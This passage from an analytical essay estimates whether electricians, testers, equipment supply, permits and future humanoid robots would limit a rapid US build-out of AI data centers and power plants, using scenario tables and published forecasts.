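Both calculations assume that the freed workers can do the remaining tasks, which is reasonable for pulling cable under AI guidance. But if the remaining task is testing relays and the freed workers are accountants, output can't rise until somebody trains the accountants or changes the rules about who may test. In the extreme case, where no task can substitute for another and nobody is retrained, automating the other 95 percent of the work adds nothing to output.

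A writer recommending a Forethought podcast interview with Binder thought the work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, because the model begins when machines can already replace every worker. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suspected that chip factories would expand more slowly than the model allows. The author doubted this but hadn't studied chips in detail. Few others have tried such calculations. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* could name only one public example of engineering work that assumes abundant AI labor, Binder's design for a solar power system.

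### How far could today's electricians stretch?

The country already has far more electricians than data centers need. At the CSIS rate of 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt, the 818,700 electricians of 2024 could wire

$$\frac{818{,}700 \times 2{,}000}{1{,}800} \approx 910{,}000 \text{ megawatts},$$

or 910 gigawatts of data centers, in a year. At the Abilene campus's rate of about 2,000 person-years per gigawatt, the figure falls to about 410 gigawatts. Either is a huge amount compared with the 10 gigawatts that SynMax expects to come online in 2026.

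These figures are upper limits that no country could reach, because every other electrical job would have to stop, including repairs at hospitals and the wiring of the power plants that the data centers need. About one electrician in six is still an apprentice, and many of the others have only wired houses. The calculation also doesn't account for where electricians live.

More realistically, if 5 percent of electricians moved to data centers, they could wire about 20 gigawatts a year at Abilene's rate. By this estimate, reallocating electricians nationwide could meet a large part of the need, though CSIS writes that reallocating existing workers can't meet it.

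The people who lose those workers would notice, as homebuilders around Abilene already have. Meta expects 5,000 construction jobs at its site in northern Louisiana. The local union there has 500 members, according to IBEW, and nearly all who want work already have it. Bontigui and colleagues count only the workers whom projects in each state can realistically attract. They expect a shortage of electricians from 2027, worst in Texas and Ohio, unless builders move more work into factories.

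### Three scenarios

The scarcest-trade formula can show how the limit might change as technology improves. Suppose a tenth of US workers in each trade work on data centers that each have their own gas plant and a short connection to the grid. The table gives the person-years of human site work per gigawatt, where "testers" are relay and commissioning technicians.

| Group | People available | Today's methods | Prefabrication and AI guidance | Capable robots |
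|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 82,000 | 2,200 | 660 | 220 |
| Pipefitters | 51,000 | 700 | 350 | 70 |
| Lineworkers | 13,200 | 200 | 150 | 20 |
| Testers | 2,100 | 50 | 35 | 15 |

Only the 2,200 figure is based mainly on real projects, and the other needs are guesses. In the second scenario, 40 percent of the electricians' site work moves to factories, and guided helpers halve the electrician-hours needed for the rest. Testers save less time because they still have to test the assembled system. In the third scenario, robots do 90 percent of the site work in the three construction trades, but a qualified person still supervises the tests and authorizes each energization.

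Dividing the people available by the need gives the gigawatts each group could complete in a year.

| Group | Today's methods | Prefabrication and AI guidance | Capable robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 37 | 124 | 373 |
| Pipefitters | 73 | 146 | 729 |
| Lineworkers | 66 | 88 | 660 |
| Testers | 42 | 60 | 140 |
| Most that can be built | 37 | 60 | 140 |

With today's methods, the country has enough electricians to build up to 37 gigawatts a year. That is almost four times the amount expected in 2026, so labor doesn't yet limit construction in the country as a whole.

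Prefabrication and guidance more than triple how much the electricians can wire, but construction rises by only about 60 percent because there are too few testers. If testing takes half as long as assumed, the number of lineworkers limits construction to 88 gigawatts instead.

In the robot scenario, the limit depends more on utilities' testing rules than on the robots' dexterity. If utilities let one qualified person oversee AI-run tests at three sites at once, testers could handle about 420 gigawatts a year, and electricians would again be the limit, at 373 gigawatts. If utilities kept a person at every test, construction might fall well short of Binder's growth path. Doubling the country's roughly 1,300 gigawatts of generating capacity in four years means adding more than 300 gigawatts a year. However, a power plant alone needs less testing than one with a data center attached.

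### Would equipment or permits run out first?

Equipment shortages will probably be the first national limit on power construction. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) models the US supply of transformers, inverters, backup power supplies and similar equipment. In the model, demand exceeds supply from 2027. By 2030, supply falls 16 percent short of demand in the baseline and 28.5 percent short if demand grows fast. Copper runs short first, and steel and nickel come close to their limits later.

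The model is more convincing about the surge in demand than about the cause of the shortage. Equipment manufacturers rarely publish their capacity, so Yao and Dvorkin estimate it from the metals available, assuming that manufacturers get about the same share of those metals as in the past. They estimate that manufacturers will use about 9,200 tons of copper in 2030, well under 1 percent of what the country uses. In a boom, manufacturers could get more by outbidding other copper buyers, such as makers of water pipes, easily. Delivery times are better evidence of a shortage. Yao and Dvorkin report that buyers now wait up to two years for a transformer, four times as long as before 2022.

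Equipment makers can also expand faster than the electrical workforce. Most factories take one to two years to build, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, and Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Training an electrician takes four or five years. If spending on both rises sharply at once, the transformers should arrive before the new electricians, and all the sites that were waiting for transformers will then need crews. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Fortune (2026) that the electrician shortage had already become a leading barrier to data center construction. That is plausible for particular regions, but nationally the shortage is more likely to become a leading barrier in the next few years than to be one this year.

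Permit delays could outlast the shortages of crews and transformers. Permitting takes months to years and is hard to predict, according to the consultancy Deloitte. AI can draft an application in minutes, but it can't shorten a public comment period or a lawsuit. Binder argues that regulation can't stop the build-out for long, because if one state refuses, construction will move next door and the neighbor will get the profits. That argument holds for data centers and solar farms, but not for a transmission line that has to cross the state that refused. Long lines are therefore the projects most likely to be waiting for permits after the shortages end.

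### From one capable robot to enough of them

The journalist Timothy B. Lee suggests that within ten years AI might be smart enough to sustain itself but lack the robot bodies to do so. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra replies that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware, and that a growing industry might have built many usable robots by then.

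For power construction, a simple calculation supports Cotra's view. A robot that works 6,000 hours a year at half a journeyman's speed would do the work of 1.5 electricians. Doing all the electrical work on 100 gigawatts of data centers a year would take 200,000 person-years, or about 133,000 of these robots. Manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and production has been doubling every six months, according to Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*. That growth rate is unlikely to last, since production started from a very small base, but three more doublings would bring it to about 128,000 a year. The whole economy would need tens of millions of robots, so builders of power plants and data centers could have enough years before everyone else if they paid for priority.

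Robots would still need trials on real sites, where the pile-driving machines fell far short of their maker's claims. If trials take one or two years and production takes one to three, labor might stop being the main limit two to five years after a robot first terminates cable as reliably as a journeyman. Nobody knows when a robot will do that. If it happens soon after AI matches people at intellectual work, equipment shortages might already delay construction so much that most of the labor shortage would add no further delay.

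If it takes a decade longer, the outcome depends on how demand grows. Training can meet a single large jump in demand in five or six years, but it can't keep up with demand that doubles every year. A class of apprentices that was large enough when it started would be 32 times too small when it finished five years later.
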